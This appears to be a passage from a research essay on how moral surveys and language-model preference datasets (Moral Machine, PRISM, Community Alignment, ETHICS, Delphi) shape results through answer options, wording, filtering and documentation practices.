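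Random choice won a majority (51.1%) in only one of these tests, a hospital dilemma in which a specialist could save either a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. One patient is younger and the other is more likely to survive, so people may have favored random choice because they found the patients' claims about equal, could not decide, or thought that nobody should rank patients by age. The answer "choose at random" does not distinguish between these reasons.

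### Wording the question itself

Answers also depend on which judgment the question asks for. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, a survey of 330 people, found that slightly more respondents preferred machines to follow ethical rules than to decide by chance. Yet respondents rated random decisions as the most just and morally right. A survey that asked only one of these questions would have favored rules or chance depending on which one it asked. The Moral Machine's question about what the car "should" do could be read as asking about either preference or justice.

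The instructions can affect people's answers as much as the question does. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes seven studies covering more than ten thousand decisions. People prompted to think as passengers became more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, and those prompted to think as pedestrians became more willing to sacrifice the passenger. Time pressure also made people more likely to sacrifice the passenger. The paper reports that telling everyone to judge as an outside observer does not necessarily remove the bias.

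Collecting more answers to one version of a question cannot show which perspective people ought to take. A designer who wants people's views as citizens has a reason to ask them to consider everyone on the road, while a carmaker predicting sales has a reason to ask them to imagine being the passenger. It would be a mistake to treat answers to one of these questions as answers to the other.

### Asking the same people again

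Even when the permitted answers and wording stay the same, people may answer differently on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared every time. The researchers changed the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions so participants would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs.

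For each repeated pair, the researchers identified the patient a participant chose more often and counted any choice of the other patient as a change. When almost everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people changed their answer no more than about 1% of the time. In controversial cases, they changed it 10 to 18% of the time on average. Someone who tossed a coin every time would have changed their answer around 40% of the time, so most people were far from answering at random. But 47 of the 52 participants in the larger of the two studies changed at least one answer to a repeated pair.

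Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In one controversial case, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to give an answer that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds to give one that matched it. A window also asked them to confirm each decision, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They changed their answers most when the rest of their choices implied that the two patients had almost equally strong claims.

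These samples were small, but Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found much the same among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. The patients in each pair differed in up to eight features, including the chance that the body would reject the kidney. On average, participants changed 6 to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair, and changed more when there were more trade-offs.

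### What this means for a model fitted to one session

Random changes make people look less decided than they are. Suppose 70% of respondents usually choose the younger of two patients and 30% usually choose the older, a gap of 40 percentage points. If everyone departs from their usual choice 15% of the time, the younger patient receives

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.64

of the choices, and the gap shrinks to 28 points. Adding more respondents would measure the 28 points more precisely but would not restore the other 12. The gap would hardly shrink in easy cases, where people rarely change their answers. A survey could therefore understate the importance of attributes that mostly appear in hard cases.

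The problem is worse for a model of one person, because there are no other people's answers to average over. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then used it to predict their choice for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person, fitted to different sessions, agreed on only about 80% of pairs, slightly more than the roughly 74% for models of different people.

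Much of this disagreement would have occurred even if people had been perfectly consistent, because 60 choices are too few to identify a person's rule exactly. When the researchers simulated people who always followed one fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions agreed on about 88% of pairs. Participants' inconsistency therefore accounts for perhaps eight of the 20 points of disagreement. Even eight points is serious if the model will help decide who gets a kidney. People's answers are also least reliable in the hard cases, which are the most useful for learning where a person draws the line.

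Some people's views also seem to drift. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues identified 153 participants whose answers, and the models fitted to their successive sessions, were both less stable than the median. Models of these people made more mistakes, which random variation in their answers could explain. But in three of four tests, the models also got worse as time passed. Purely random answers would have produced a constant error rate, so at least part of the change was probably a shift in how these people weighed the features.

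Many of the more consistent participants relied increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a model should follow their later answers, or they may have got tired and started saving effort, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even when researchers collect them repeatedly, don't show why a person's answers changed.

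A survey can adapt to the respondent through active learning, in which an algorithm uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, to reduce the number of questions needed. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this on simulated respondents. It worked well when their answers varied only a little. When respondents changed their views drastically and there were many features to consider, it did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because it kept relying on answers that no longer applied.

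### Deciding which answers to allow

A respondent may decline to choose between two patients for several reasons. They may think the patients have equally strong claims and either outcome would be fine. They may think the difference between the patients must never count. They may not know which patient to choose, or they may reject the question, for instance because they believe no machine should make such a decision, a view that Bigman and Gray found in earlier research.

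People may decline to favor either of two patients for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different response. If they think the patients have equal claims, an algorithm can choose between them at random. If they think an attribute must not count, the designer should remove it from the algorithm. People who don't know may need more information or more time, and people who reject the question are objecting to the whole project. A single button marked "treat equally" is likely to attract all four groups, so a survey should offer a separate answer for each.

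Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients may pick a different one each time and still have a stable view. In a forced choice, this person looks the same as someone who keeps changing their mind. The choice still matters to the patients, so a hospital would need a fair way to choose between them.

Extra answers help little if researchers discard them in the analysis. In Bigman and Gray's original question about age, 22.2% of respondents wanted to save children and 0.5% wanted to save the elderly. If Bigman and Gray had left out everyone who chose equality, they would have reported that 98% of the remaining respondents favoured children, slightly more than in the forced choice. The same problem can arise when people compare the responses of language models and researchers discard the ties. Researchers should report the share of each answer among all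 respondents, including those who refused to choose.

The main argument against extra answers is that they let people avoid hard decisions. A car with failed brakes has to go somewhere, and Awad and colleagues value their method because it measures how people weigh conflicting moral priorities. A survey can offer extra answers and still measure this by first asking whether an attribute should count, and then asking everyone what the car should do if it can't save both groups. The follow-up question should name possible rules, such as staying on course or choosing at random. The answers to it show how people break ties, and researchers shouldn't report them as evidence that people want the attribute to count.

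Asking for reasons helps separate people who gave the same answer on different grounds, or who changed their answer between sessions. Reading and classifying the replies takes time, so a designer might ask only about a few close cases. People's explanations also aren't always accurate. When Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked participants who had finished all five sessions to rank the features by importance, the rankings did not always match the participants' choices. Respondents could also rate how strongly they favour an option, which would at least separate close calls from firm convictions.

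Repeating a few of the hardest questions in a later session shows how far to trust a single answer. Boerstler and colleagues think one session may be enough when the stakes are low or the answers are likely to be clear. But they argue that policies on matters as important as who gets a kidney should not be based on studies that never check whether people would answer the same way again.

Finally, the designer can test the wording with a split sample, which randomly assigns each person one version of a question. The versions could say that the car will "treat both equally", "kill without regard to age", or "choose at random whom to kill". By a standard calculation, detecting a difference between 60% and 70% support takes roughly 350 people per version, which most of the surveys described here could easily recruit. If the versions give similar results, the designer can be more confident in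 the answer. If they don't, a larger sample won't show which wording is right, and the designer should report all the results and give most weight to the version that describes what the car would actually do.

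## The same choices in datasets used to train and test language models

Developers of chatbots also ask people to choose between pieces of text. A person reads a prompt, such as "I'm struggling with a loss", and picks the best of two or more replies, which usually come from a language model. A preference dataset is a collection of these choices. The most common way to use one is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will pick, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly on the reward model. Other datasets pair short descriptions of actions with people's verdicts on them, and researchers use these mainly to test what a model has learned about morality.

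Each decision in the design of a survey has a counterpart here:

| In a moral survey | In a dataset of text |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Prompts, or descriptions of actions |
| Attributes | Ways in which the candidate replies differ |
| Permitted answers | Picking one reply, ranking them, or moving a slider |
| Wording of the question | Instructions to the people who rate the replies |
| Excluded attributes and cases | Examples the developers filter out |

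The designer of a conjoint experiment decides in advance how the options will differ. The developers of most preference datasets leave this to the language model that writes the options.

### When every reply shares the same value

Suppose people who type "I'm struggling with a loss" differ in whether they want religious comfort and how long a reply they like. A simple reward model could score each reply as

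score = *w* × *s* + *v* × *b*,

where *s* is 1 if the reply mentions faith and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is 1 if the reply is short and 0 if it is long, and *w* and *v* are the weights the model has to learn. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients, the probability that someone picks reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

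A religious person might have *w* = 2 and *v* = 1, and an atheist who is put off by religious comfort might have *w* = −2 and *v* = 1. Suppose both compare two secular replies, of which only A is short. Since *s* is 0 for both replies, *w* does not affect the scores. A scores 1 higher for each person, so each picks A 73% of the time. Their choices would fit any value of *w* equally well, however many secular replies they compared.

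If B is instead a long reply that mentions faith, the religious person picks it 73% of the time and the atheist only 5%, so a few dozen choices would be enough to tell them apart.

A preference missing for this reason is easy to mistake for indifference. The dataset may include choices made by thousands of religious raters, and the reward model may predict those choices well, but it will have learned nothing about what these raters want from a reply about grief.

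### Community Alignment

The grief example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly Meta researchers, wanted to know whether replies from real models vary enough for developers to learn what different people prefer.

They measured variety along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

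The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had picked three of the replies by hand, one at each end of a value dimension and one in the middle. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used another model to place each answer on the two dimensions.

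In every country, participants' average choices were spread across all four combinations of values. The models' English answers nearly all fell on the secular and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of participants matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

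The 41% probably overstates the gap. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each score averages about seven choices, minus any of the ordinary Llama reply, which the main analysis left out. Picking at random among three replies to seven prompts would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the spread among people is chance. The models' scores have much less of this noise because each averages answers to all the prompts. People also chose from replies that the researchers had deliberately made different, while the models gave their first answer.

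Another of the team's results avoids these problems and matters more for training. Developers usually get candidate replies by asking one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four such replies included a traditional one, and 30% included a survival one. A model that gave a traditional reply to 4% of requests would produce about the 15% figure, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. In the other 85% of sets, raters could not express a preference for tradition over secularism. Changing the amount of randomness did not reliably help, because a model can vary its words without varying the values it expresses.

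As a simple remedy, the researchers asked a single model to write all four replies at once and told it that the replies should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%.

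Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this improved learning. They paired prompts from an existing dataset, PRISM, with replies from one model, replies from 21 models, or deliberately diverse replies from one model. A judge model always picked the reply closer to a chosen value, such as tradition, and the team tried four standard methods of steering a model towards these picks. With ordinary replies, whether from one model or 21, the methods that retrained the model did little better than chance. With the diverse replies, the retrained models beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. The judge made mistakes, but it was the same in all three conditions, so the difference must come from the replies. Real people would give a weaker signal than this judge, which chose by a single value, because they also care about accuracy and style.

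The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same prompt. Raters explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

The designers still decided which values to look for. Their main analysis uses Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, which they accept don't cover all human values. They reason, soundly, that if ordinary datasets fail on two of the best-studied dimensions, they are unlikely to do better on obscure ones. But success on these two dimensions doesn't show that the new dataset captures other values, such as views about animals or duties to future generations. The instruction to be diverse also doesn't define diversity, so the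 range of replies depends on the model. If the model produces a caricature of a traditional reply, religious raters may reject it because it is clumsy, and a reward model could treat the rejection as a dislike of religion.

### Who rates the replies, and what they talk about

PRISM, the source of those prompts, had addressed a different weakness of earlier datasets, which often relied on small groups of crowdworkers or people in the technology industry. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. All spoke English, and the group as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

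In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They wrote their own prompts, so no researcher chose the scenarios directly. But Kirk and colleagues asked each person for two conversations about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to the first prompt in each conversation, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

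These instructions strongly affected what people talked about. When asked for a controversial conversation, they more often discussed abortion, gender and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and when given no guidance, they more often discussed recipes, travel and popular culture. The topics affected which models people preferred. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. OpenAI's models ranked much lower than on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people more often ask for help with tasks such as coding. A ranking of models is thus an average over prompts, just as an AMCE is an average over scenarios, and whoever chooses the mix of prompts decides how much each kind counts.

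The models' ranking also changed with the choice of participants. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random groups of 100 people varied widely.

They also simulated letting one group pick a model for everyone. They drew a small group of participants at random, chose the model that group rated highest, and checked how well it suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others rated poorly. Groups of 100 American men made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to make slightly better choices than mixed groups for the whole sample, but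 worse ones for participants who were not white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white group.

No model was the favorite of most participants in the American sample. Even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared alongside three others.

Letting people talk freely makes their scores harder to interpret, because two replies in PRISM could differ in content, tone, length and layout at once. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay under about 50 words so that length would matter less. Longer replies still scored higher, as did those that ended with a question, while refusals scored lower. Features of this kind explained only about 6% of the variation in scores, but they could still skew a reward model. If a chatbot refuses to discuss abortion more often than it refuses to discuss recipes,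 low scores for its abortion replies may reflect annoyance at refusals more than the raters' views on abortion.

### What raters are told to look for

PRISM gave participants no definition of a good reply, but other datasets do. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Its raters had to consider whether replies were helpful, honest and harmless, but the training process reduced their judgments to a single score. A rater who prefers a frank reply to a gentle one has put honesty above kindness, but the score records only which reply the rater preferred.

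Instructions can also tell raters whose view to take. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) describe ETHICS, a widely used test of moral knowledge. For part of it, they had crowdworkers rank situations by how pleasant a typical person from the United States would think they were for the person in them. The rankings therefore reflect what the workers believe typical Americans feel, which may differ from both the workers' own feelings and those of actual Americans.

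Some people may not want a model to reflect their values at all. Before the PRISM conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the user's own values averaged only 54, and ratings varied widely. A dataset of comparisons can't capture this disagreement, because every choice becomes a preference for the model to follow.

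### Removing the cases people disagree about

The ETHICS dataset contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. A typical example describes an action in a sentence or two, to be labelled as wrong or not wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases, so they told the crowdworkers who wrote the short everyday examples to describe one action that was clearly wrong and another that was not clearly wrong. The team avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Other workers then labelled each example again, and the team threw out those with low agreement. For longer stories, they used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of voters agreed, and they removed posts that were highly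 political or sexual.

This makes sense for a test of basic moral knowledge. A model that can't tell that it is wrong to feed a neighbour's dog spoiled meat has failed in a way that nobody would dispute, while a "wrong" answer about capital punishment might only show that the model disagrees with the person who marked it. But agreement depends on the question as well as on the people. Bigman and Gray's results on self-driving cars show what a 95% rule would have done to two of their questions:

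| Whom should the car save? | Answers offered | Most common answer | Kept under a 95% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children or the elderly | Two | Save children (96.1%) | Yes |
| Children or the elderly | Two, or treat equally | Treat equally (77.3%) | No |
| Women or men | Two | Save women (87.7%) | No |
| Women or men | Two, or treat equally | Treat equally (97.9%) | Yes |

If the survey forced a choice, the filtered dataset would teach a model that cars should save children, and would leave out gender. If the survey allowed the third answer, the dataset would teach that cars should treat women and men equally, and would leave out age. Everything in either dataset would look uncontroversial.

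Hendrycks and colleagues also collected their examples and votes from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. When people in India took the everyday-morality test, they matched the official answers 93.9% of the time. High agreement would be expected on questions chosen to be easy, and it doesn't show how much the two groups would have differed on the discarded questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues did keep about a thousand contested stories in a separate set, to test whether models could recognise disagreement. Models in 2020 mostly couldn't. Given one contested and one clear case, the best model was more uncertain about the contested case 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Today's models may well do better, but developers can test this only if someone has kept the contested cases.

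Researchers still test models on settled cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that they focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses ETHICS, along with a larger collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank. A high score on ETHICS shows that a model can identify what most people in three countries consider obvious, but it can't show how the model handles a contested question such as euthanasia.

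### Delphi and its critics

The Norm Bank began as the training data for Delphi, a model that gives short moral verdicts on whatever a user types. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) called it a "moral textbook" for machines. It holds 1.7 million judgments, most of them from Social Chemistry, an earlier dataset of everyday situations. About 21,000 come from ETHICS, so that part of the Norm Bank also leaves out contested examples. Delphi judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is acceptable, and that killing one to please a child is wrong. It matched the Norm Bank's labels on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time.

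In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that for a model to learn morality from examples like the Norm Bank's, the examples have to represent all the situations that call for moral judgment, and that nobody knows what a representative sample would look like. The Norm Bank's source datasets all drew at least partly on Reddit, and three relied largely on the forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. People post there about weddings and flatmates far more often than about tax evasion or war.

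Talat and colleagues also object that many of the judgments aren't moral. Delphi's answer was "you shouldn't" for both a Mormon drinking coffee and a pregnant woman drinking it, although one is a religious rule and the other is health advice. The short texts also leave out context that could change the verdict. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, but Talat and colleagues argue that a machine makes normative claims when it tells users what is right or wrong. Averaging many people's verdicts would then present the majority's prejudices as ethics. They give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is widespread in parts of Europe.

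A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), defends learning from examples as a way to reduce the role of the researchers' own values. The team argue that someone who writes down moral principles for a machine must first decide which ones to consider, whereas using a large collection of other people's judgments requires fewer such decisions. They accept that complete neutrality may be impossible and that some value-laden choices were inevitable. They also say that most of their crowdworkers were educated white Americans, and that they don't necessarily endorse the judgments they released. On mixing moral norms with other norms, they cite psychologists who find no coherent line between morality and social convention.

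The last point is a fair answer about etiquette, but less so about medical advice. The claim about neutrality is harder to accept. Using other people's judgments spares a researcher from deciding whether a particular act is wrong, but someone still has to make the larger decisions about which acts to ask about, which forum to draw on and how much disagreement to tolerate. For the Norm Bank, earlier teams had already made many of these decisions for other purposes.

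The team tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that various groups of people have human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. The team then collected users' questions that Delphi had got wrong, many of them about race and other matters of social justice, and had crowdworkers judge them. Training on the new judgments cut the error rate to 0.7%. Crowdworkers still made the judgments, but the researchers chose which gaps to fill, and they describe the method as an approximation to imposing principles from above.

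Wording had an even larger effect. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the original Delphi's error rate from 1.3% to 0.2%. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have come from the original wording, which can be taken as a factual claim about whether people are able to exercise their rights, as many poor people are not.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can also train a model to follow written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that companies generally write these principles without public participation. The one more participatory attempt they found, Collective Constitutional AI, involved only people in the United States, who proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals.

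An open call for proposals avoids the problem of a fixed list, but the organisers removed some statements before the vote. Removing duplicates does no harm, but rejecting a statement because it is offensive, off-topic or hard to put into practice means deciding which views count, and nobody can tell from the votes how much support it would have had. Freedman and colleagues faced the same problem when they discarded some of their participants' suggestions before counting which attributes people had mentioned most.

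In 2025, OpenAI sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company had already written the rules, so it had to decide which disagreements justified changing them. People's answers could show that a rule was unpopular, but not whether that was a good reason to revise it.

### Looking for values afterwards

Most preference datasets come without a list of the values they contain, so some researchers have tried to identify those values by reading the data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of values from journals in philosophy, ethics and the study of technology. They sorted 6,501 items from a large Anthropic preference dataset into these categories, then trained a model to label the rest of that dataset and two others.

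Of the 6,501 items, 37% were classified under information seeking, 31% under wisdom and knowledge, and only 3% under justice and rights. Obi and colleagues conclude that the data underrepresent social and civic values, and that models trained on the data may handle such matters badly.

The labels seem to describe what people were talking about more than what they valued. In one item labeled civility and tolerance, a user asks for ways to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant replies with a joke about redefining the word "woman". Raters had preferred that reply. Obi and colleagues rightly present the item as a harmful example, but it still counts toward the total for civility and tolerance.

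A comparison within the Anthropic data supports the same conclusion. Wisdom and knowledge accounts for 33.84% of the conversations ending in the reply raters chose and 33.71% of those ending in the reply they rejected. For justice and rights, both figures are 1.76%. If a label nearly always applies to both replies, it can't explain why people preferred one, just as *w* dropped out of the comparison between two secular replies. The method may also have hidden real differences, because the two versions of a conversation are identical up to the final reply and the labelling model read only about the first hundred words. In long conversations, it may not have reached the part that differed.

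The coders also had no "none of these" option. They labeled all 6,501 items using the seven categories, so the audit could not have revealed an eighth value. Moral Machine visitors are similarly limited because they have to pick one of two pictures.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used a longer list and more revealing material. Before the PRISM conversations, all 1,500 participants had written a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. One researcher first read every answer and labelled 400 of them without a list. The pair then adopted an existing list based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Where it didn't fit, they added codes for sounding human and for seeking a relationship with the user, and adapted three existing codes, turning one into a code for safety restrictions. They also recorded whether each person wanted the quality, rejected it or had mixed feelings.

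Without the first reading, they might have missed one of the sharpest disagreements in the data. Of the 229 people who mentioned sounding human, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and 22 were mixed. Counting mentions alone would have made sounding human look like a popular request.

Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of a question, and a few wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were suppressing. A reward model trained to be "truthful" would have to favour one of these over the others, and the code doesn't indicate which. Many answers were also conditional, such as that a model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and coding them as wanted, rejected or mixed leaves out the condition.

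Ten of the 51 values on the list, including democracy and forgiveness, received no requests. People may still want AI models to respect democracy. Participants wrote about 40 words each, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale caution that such answers reflect what is at the top of people's minds. Some concerns may also have been counted under another heading. For example, 265 people objected to models that are biased or try to sway users, which someone with a different list might have counted as a concern about democracy.

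Two people who coded the same answers with this list agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Obi and colleagues reached 0.85 on a similar measure, after several rounds of discussion and with only seven categories. Broad categories are easier to agree on, so a high score shows that coders apply a list consistently but doesn't show that the list is good.

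An auditor can reduce these problems by reading a random sample before choosing codes, including a "none of these" option, and recording whether a person is for or against each value. In a preference dataset, the most useful step is to compare the chosen and rejected replies within each pair. If the replies almost never differ on religion, the auditor can report that the data contain almost no evidence about religious preferences, even if many prompts mention religion.

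## Recording what was left out and why

An auditor can find out what a dataset lacks by comparing chosen and rejected replies, but not whether the designers left it out as irrelevant, impermissible or impractical. A useful record would list the attributes and answers that the designers considered but left out, why they left each one out, and who decided. None of the best-known standard forms for documenting datasets and surveys covers all of this.

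### What the existing forms cover

Electronic components come with datasheets that describe how they behave and what they are for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets, with more than fifty questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and cleaned it, and how others should use it.

"Datasheets for Datasets" includes the question "Is any information missing from individual instances?", with a note that this "does not include intentionally removed information". In the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues, an instance is one choice between two patients, and every instance includes both patients' age, drinking and history of skin cancer. A datasheet for that study could truthfully report that nothing is missing, even though no participant knew whether a patient had children. Other questions ask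 whether the dataset's creators removed any instances and whether they kept the raw data. The answers would reveal that Hendrycks and colleagues filtered contested examples out of ETHICS, but they would not reveal an attribute that was never in the data.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed their data statements, also from 2018, for collections of text. As *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains, these require details of the language variety and the speakers' demographics. They also include a rationale for the texts the creators chose, but not for those they rejected.

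*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions for teams that pay online workers to label data. It asks "How did you choose the specific wording of your task instructions?" and what the team assumed about the workers. It also asks "Are there certain perspectives that would be harmful to include?" and, if so, how the team screened them out. This last question is directly about excluding people, not attributes or answers.

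In their worked example, an imaginary team wants workers to rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity. To keep out members of hateful online communities, it shows workers several tweets it considers unambiguously toxic and rejects anyone who fails to label them toxic. Because the team records this candidly, readers can see that its own judgment helped decide whose ratings would count.

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended in June, requires researchers to publish the exact questions, response options and instructions, along with any earlier text that might influence the answers. They must also name the sponsor and the original funder, and state whether AI generated any of the responses. A report on the Moral Machine that followed these rules would show that visitors had two pictures to choose from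 and no third button, but it would not have to explain why. AAPOR requires researchers to disclose their rules for including or excluding material in content analysis, the study of existing texts such as news reports, but has no such requirement for survey questions.

Health economists have a 26-item checklist for reporting choice experiments, DIRECT. Its developers reviewed earlier work and then consulted 45 experts, according to the University of Melbourne's *Publication of the DIRECT checklist*. The *Supplementary material* by Ride, Goranitis and colleagues explains each item. Researchers should describe how they derived the attributes and levels, give the final list, and report whether respondents could opt out of choosing. The reason given for the first of these is that poor reporting leaves readers "uncertain as to why attributes were included or excluded", but the checklist has no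 item requiring a list of rejected attributes.

A separate guideline by Hollin, Coast and Bridges covers the interviews and focus groups researchers use to develop attributes. *Patient Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* lists the guideline's recommendations, which include reporting who ran the focus groups but not who chose the final attributes.

| Form | Attributes considered and rejected | Reason for rejection | Who decided | Answers not offered |
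|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | No | No | Only who created and funded the dataset | No |
| Data statements | No | No, only why the creators chose the texts they used | No | No |
| CrowdWorkSheets | No | Only for screening out workers | No | No |
| AAPOR | No | No | Only who ran and paid for the research | Readers can infer them from the published options |
| DIRECT | No, only how researchers derived the final list | Only if the account of the derivation includes it | No | Only whether respondents could opt out |

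Two less familiar lists come closer to covering what was left out and why. *TEDI* (2025) checks whether documentation explains why a dataset includes or excludes certain content, but only for privacy-sensitive content. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked whether dataset creators describe other ways they could have sampled, cleaned or labelled their data, and found that hardly any did.

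### How people fill them in

Rondina and colleagues examined the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four websites. Some of the information missing from those pages may be in research papers, which they did not check.

| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| What each item in the dataset is | 92% |
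| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the creators sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| Other ways they could have done so | 2% |
| Uses they advise against | 2% |

The websites' forms made a large difference to what was recorded. Two sites have a field for links to papers that use the data, and such links appeared for 92% of datasets on one and 100% on the other. They appeared for none on the two sites without that field. Adding a field for rejected alternatives would probably lead more people to record them, though the entries might not be informative.

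The largest study, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), analysed all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a dataset card, the site's documentation page, with any text on it. Another 27% had a blank card.

The site suggests five sections for a card. Among datasets with some text on their cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had all five, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But any text under the right heading counted as a completed section, so these figures are weak evidence of quality. In the top 100 cards, the description of the dataset took up 36.2% of the text and the section on its structure took up 33.6%. The section on social impact, biases and limitations, where a reader might look for exclusions, took up 2.1%.

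More recent work has found similar gaps. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that data cards cover structure and collection well but still neglect limitations and legal and ethical matters. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model agreed with carefully checked human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. The papers often reported how researchers recruited annotators and how much the annotators labelled, but left out the annotators' training, pay and background and how disagreements were settled. Reporting improved over the period. The study's 26 categories describe the annotators and the procedure, so a paper could cover all of them without mentioning a label that the researchers had considered and dropped.

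The same is true of DIRECT. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* used the checklist to score 27 choice experiments, and all 27 received full marks for attributes and levels. Lo, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns in Attribute Selection and Development Reporting in Patient Preference Studies*, looked more closely at 28 experiments with patients. They recorded whether researchers explained how each step of their preparation had affected the choice of attributes:

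| Method | Studies using it | Share explaining how it affected the choice of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, rating or voting on attributes | 17 | 82% |
| Interviews and focus groups with patients | 27 | 52% |
| Consulting experts | 21 | 38% |
| Testing a draft survey with patients | 7 | 29% |
| Pilot survey | 13 | 23% |
| Literature review | 21 | 14% |

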